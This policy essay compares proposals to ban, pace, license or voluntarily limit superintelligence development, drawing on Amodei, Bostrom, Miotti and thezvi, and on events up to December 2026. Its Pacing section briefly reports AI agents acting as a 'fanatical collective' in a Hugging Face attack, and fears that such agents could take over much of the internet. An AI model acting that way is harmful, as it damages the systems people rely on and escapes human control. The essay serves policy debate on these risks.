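Scher and colleagues want a ban, but expect a Chinese company to catch up about six months after an American halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In June, Anthropic had concluded that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part, the Council on Foreign Relations reported.

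Campaigners reply that they want every country to stop. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, proposes that a group of strong countries ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements with others, and deter anyone who refuses. They could use the West's control over the chip supply to check compliance. But the American and British bills would take effect at home before any such agreement existed, so the objection still applies until one is reached.

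How much a country would lose in those years depends on what its rivals could do after catching up. A company that is behind can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, but it has nobody to copy once it catches up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially when judged by whether China could push the frontier much further by itself. An American halt might therefore slow Chinese companies too, though nobody has tested this.

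The case for a halt also depends on what people fear. If superintelligence will obey whoever builds it, coming second to a dictatorship would be terrible. If nobody can control it, the United States building it first would protect nobody, and a halt would at least stop some of the companies most likely to build it.

Amodei wants the United States to slow down while keeping advanced chips from China. The chip controls would make it safer for the United States to slow down alone, but they also give China a reason not to join an agreement. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

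### What people lose by waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, starts with a choice between building it now and never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligent medicine kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the chance that superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Building it increases life expectancy if

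(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

These figures are of little use in judging a temporary ban, because people could also build superintelligence later, when it might be safer. Under Bostrom's second model, which includes this option, it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low and otherwise to wait a few years. The best delay is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. If the risk is extremely high and never falls, it is best never to launch.

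The comparison depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose, for example, that superintelligence built today has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of research would cut this to 1%. Building it now gives people a 90% chance of reaching the long life. The model assumes a constant risk of death, so an average of 40 remaining years means that 2.5% of people die each year. Only 78% would survive a ten-year wait, and 77% would reach the long life after the 1% risk, so waiting looks worse.

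But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population each year. At that rate, 93% would survive a ten-year wait and 92% would reach the long life, which makes waiting slightly better. If research cut the risk only to 8%, the share reaching the long life would be 85%, and waiting would be worse again. The case for a long ban therefore depends on safety research making substantial progress, which is also the weakest premise in the argument for putting control first.

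In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He warns in the online version that a full answer would have to consider other factors, including the risk to humanity's whole future. Many people want a ban mainly because of that risk, since extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. A commenter defending the paper points out that voters and governments seldom give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. This is true, but it doesn't show that they are right to discount those people. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the paper's conclusion "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

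Supporters of a ban also argue that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. *Keep The Future Human* proposes "Tool AI", in which people make the important decisions and any autonomous parts have guaranteed limits. Such tools might well find new drugs, but nobody knows whether they could stop ageing, and stopping ageing provides most of the benefit in Bostrom's calculation. Even a short delay would lead to some preventable deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

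### A leap when the ban ends

A ban could make superintelligence arrive more suddenly. Suppose it stopped large training runs for five years but let chipmakers and researchers carry on. At the long-run rates given by Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar would grow 7.6-fold, and the compute needed for a given level of ability would fall 243-fold. The first company to resume could then, on its old budget, train a model with the equivalent of about 1,800 times as much compute. Without a ban, companies would make the same progress over several generations of models, and people could learn from each.

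The treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce the jump by restricting research and chip production. If algorithms stopped improving but chips didn't, only the 7.6-fold gain would remain. Governments could also end the ban gradually. A limit that rose tenfold a year would spread the 1,800-fold jump over a little more than three years, though companies would press for a faster schedule once they could go further.

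A law that forbids only superintelligence would do the least to prevent a sudden jump in capability when the ban ended. Companies could collect the chips, methods and data they needed, train models just below the legal limit, and cross it the day the ban was lifted.

For many of the cases he models, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Amodei makes a similar point about timing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but argues that today's models are worth slowing down to study.

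A late pause gives researchers better systems to study, but somebody has to recognise when to pause, and the company has to stop when its newest model is most valuable. An early ban avoids both problems but leaves researchers with weaker models to study.

### Power, secrecy and the wrong target

Enforcing a ban requires power over computing and research, which a government could abuse. Miotti says that his plan needs only a coalition, not a global regulator, but the coalition's members would still decide which projects in other countries to stop, and they could abuse that power too. A government that exempted its own military from the ban would have even more power, because nobody else in the country would be allowed to build the banned systems.

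How much power a ban gives the government depends on what it restricts. Inspectors who count chips in large data centres have to watch far fewer people than inspectors who enforce a ban on research. Courts could review the inspectors' decisions, and legislators could apply the ban to the armed forces. The objection about government power also applies to licensing, which lets officials choose the few companies allowed to develop the most powerful AI.

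A ban might also push research into secrecy. Outsiders now have some influence on the leading developers. For example, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. A secret project would not face this pressure, and its staff could not warn the public without admitting to a crime.

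A project that secretly broke the ban couldn't sell its models or raise money from ordinary investors, so the ban would probably stop most commercial development and leave a few government-funded projects. Whether this would be safer depends on how many governments ran such projects and how careful they were without outside oversight.

Another objection applies mainly to bans on recursive self-improvement. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, warns that rules aimed at an unimportant route to disaster could hold back useful work, including discoveries that make AI safer, while people overlook more important routes. He doubts the usual story in which an AI chooses to improve itself, because a more capable successor could threaten it much as AI threatens people. He may be right about an AI acting on its own wishes, but companies already direct AI systems to help build better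 ones, and this can continue whether or not the systems want it.

### Pacing

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a group of agents had behaved like a fanatical collective in the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

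Besides embedding evaluators in each company, he proposes limits on the pace of progress, agreed among democratic countries and their companies, and wider coordination that includes China. He does not want to stop training or technical progress. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* mentions better security around biological laboratories as another use for the time.

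Other company heads agreed, at least in general terms. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk endorsed the essay. He thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold back what they developed. Pacing as Musk describes it would do little to limit recursive self-improvement inside the companies.

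Supporters also disagree about how much to slow down. Dean Ball, who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's" (thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Under Ball's version, AI progress could keep accelerating for some time before anyone had to slow down.

Amodei's November essay is more specific, calling for laws that require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, as well as limits on self-improvement and on the general pace of progress. The limit on self-improvement would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a substantially more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An authority could extend the wait considerably, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. Anthropic has adopted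 its own 14-day wait, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

Suppose a company takes three months to produce each new model and needs that model to start on the next. Without a wait, it produces four models a year. A 14-day wait reduces this to about 3.5, a 60-day wait to 2.4 and a 90-day wait to two. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could continue research with its older models during the wait. It might also avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as substantial.

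Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, considers the proposed waits too short and says nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Sanders likewise said that a driver racing towards a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

Miotti likewise argues that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". That is too strong, because a slowdown reduces the risk if researchers can use the extra time to make AI safer. If they can't, a temporary ban also only postpones the danger. A ban's main advantage over a slowdown is that it stays in place until somebody has shown that the research succeeded. Under pacing, the next model arrives after the wait unless an authority intervenes.

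Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. thezvi notes that he doesn't explain why he believes it can be done safely now, or how he would find out if he was wrong. thezvi also wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant developer took part. If he said yes, his disagreement with the campaigners would be mostly about China and enforcement, whereas if he said no, it would be about the benefits of AI and how likely a disaster is.

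Pacing could at least start soon. The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, and that setting up the rules would take little time.

### Licensing and audits without a ban

A licensing system would let companies build more capable AI if they satisfied a regulator each time. Bengio wants developers to prove that a system is safe before they train it. Under Amodei's proposals, which are similar in some respects, the government could block models it considered unsafe, and companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. He also argues that obeying the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free to adopt stricter laws.

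Licensing doesn't require a legal definition of superintelligence, and it lets a regulator approve a model for only some uses. It also doesn't penalize work that turns out to be safe.

The main difficulty is that the regulator may be unable to judge the evidence. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This criticism is persuasive for systems more capable than their examiners, but less so for today's models, in which tests have found real faults.

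Companies can also comply with a rule without serving its purpose. thezvi thinks it would be hard to write a requirement for risk reports that a determined developer couldn't game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's AI safety law, and kept a separate policy of its own.

The name of the law, licence or ban, matters less than what the regulator must do when it can't tell whether a system is safe. If it must refuse, licensing would work as a conditional ban, because a company could build a superintelligence only after making a convincing safety case, which nobody can make now. If it must approve unless it can show that the system is dangerous, companies could go ahead with the systems that are least understood.

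Anthropic's lobbying suggests that companies will contest this point. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agreed with much of Amodei's November essay. But he said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. The draft would also override some state laws. Bullock challenged Anthropic to support a bill that did what Amodei's essay describes.

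### Voluntary limits

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies on the companies to check themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for dangerous abilities in computer security, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
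2. An internal team checks that these controls work and has problems fixed.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The Accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, so companies could choose examiners of very different quality. It doesn't limit how capable a model may become. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal duties (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

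Companies can abandon voluntary limits. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped this pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had earlier proposed a similar exception, under which companies would set themselves speed limits but break them if they would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

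The exception makes sense for one company, since a careful developer that stops may leave development to careless ones. But if two leading companies are level and both follow the February rule, neither has a significant lead, so neither pauses, and the promise fails when competition is most intense. A law that applied to both companies would avoid this, at least within one country.

Voluntary restraint has still achieved something. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Yet it had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, and OpenAI also kept releasing models, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Both companies replied that they meant to slow development, not stop it. Before its shares began trading that month, Anthropic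 repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial goals.

### Carrying on

The Trump administration opposes both a ban and a slowdown. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as saying that the United States rejects "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology or destroy its potential. He calls the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that people have to watch. Alberto reports that Trump also sees a contest with other countries, and that he answered Amodei's September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins".

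The administration wants some supervision of AI. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. In October, he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, which was to report on the risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The report would therefore be due at about the beginning of February 2027. Miotti quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

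Some people who worry about self-improving AI still hesitate to regulate it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out that there are no security rules for frontier laboratories, no testing requirements for AI designed by other AI systems, and no specific legal limits on what companies may do with the results. Ball, who writes the newsletter, nevertheless opposes such standards for now because he doubts that policymakers could design them well.

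His doubt applies even more strongly to a ban, which needs better definitions than a testing rule. But officials won't learn much about regulating AI by leaving it alone, and the longer they wait, the more capable the systems will be when they start. Carrying on is the best policy if the danger is small or the companies can manage it. If the danger is as large as Amodei himself describes, carrying on means relying on voluntary promises from companies that have already weakened some of them.

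### Where governments stood by December 2026

AI legislation had largely stalled in Congress, but Democrats won both houses in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined the calls for an AI bill. Few have gone as far as Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for the new year. Trump can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029.

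Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed at the Labour Party's autumn conference that the country had already "effectively banned superintelligence". He said that it lacks the necessary data centres and energy, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer who uses their work without permission, but a company with enough licensed data would be free to train a model. As of 8 October, Narayan saw no need for a bill, while the prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a global code on AI.

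Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. His statement is close to the principle behind the proposals for a ban, but it does not commit China to any specific action.

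The president of the European Commission signed the September call by heads of government. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it sets no limit on the models' abilities.

The United States and China have made a modest start on cooperation. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then announced that it had begun. He said the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

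After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement. The direct channel resembles part of the second stage of the path to a treaty that Scher and colleagues outline. The two governments have not announced talks on limits, which would be the third stage.

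### The slow talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent much longer discussing weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing to binding rules. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026. Seven countries had proposed opening negotiations, and activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. Tegmark complained that this was the 14th year in which states had settled for talk.

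The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. A ban on superintelligence negotiated this way would probably take too long to matter. Starting with only the United States and China, as Scher and colleagues propose, might be faster.

Supporters of a ban could also leave a slow forum and proceed without the countries that object. Campaigners against landmines did this in 1996, after negotiations under the same convention disappointed them, and had a treaty ready for signature in about 14 months. The United States, China and Russia never joined it. The treaty still did a lot of good, because most countries that signed had mines to destroy or might have laid them. But a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would not bind the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.
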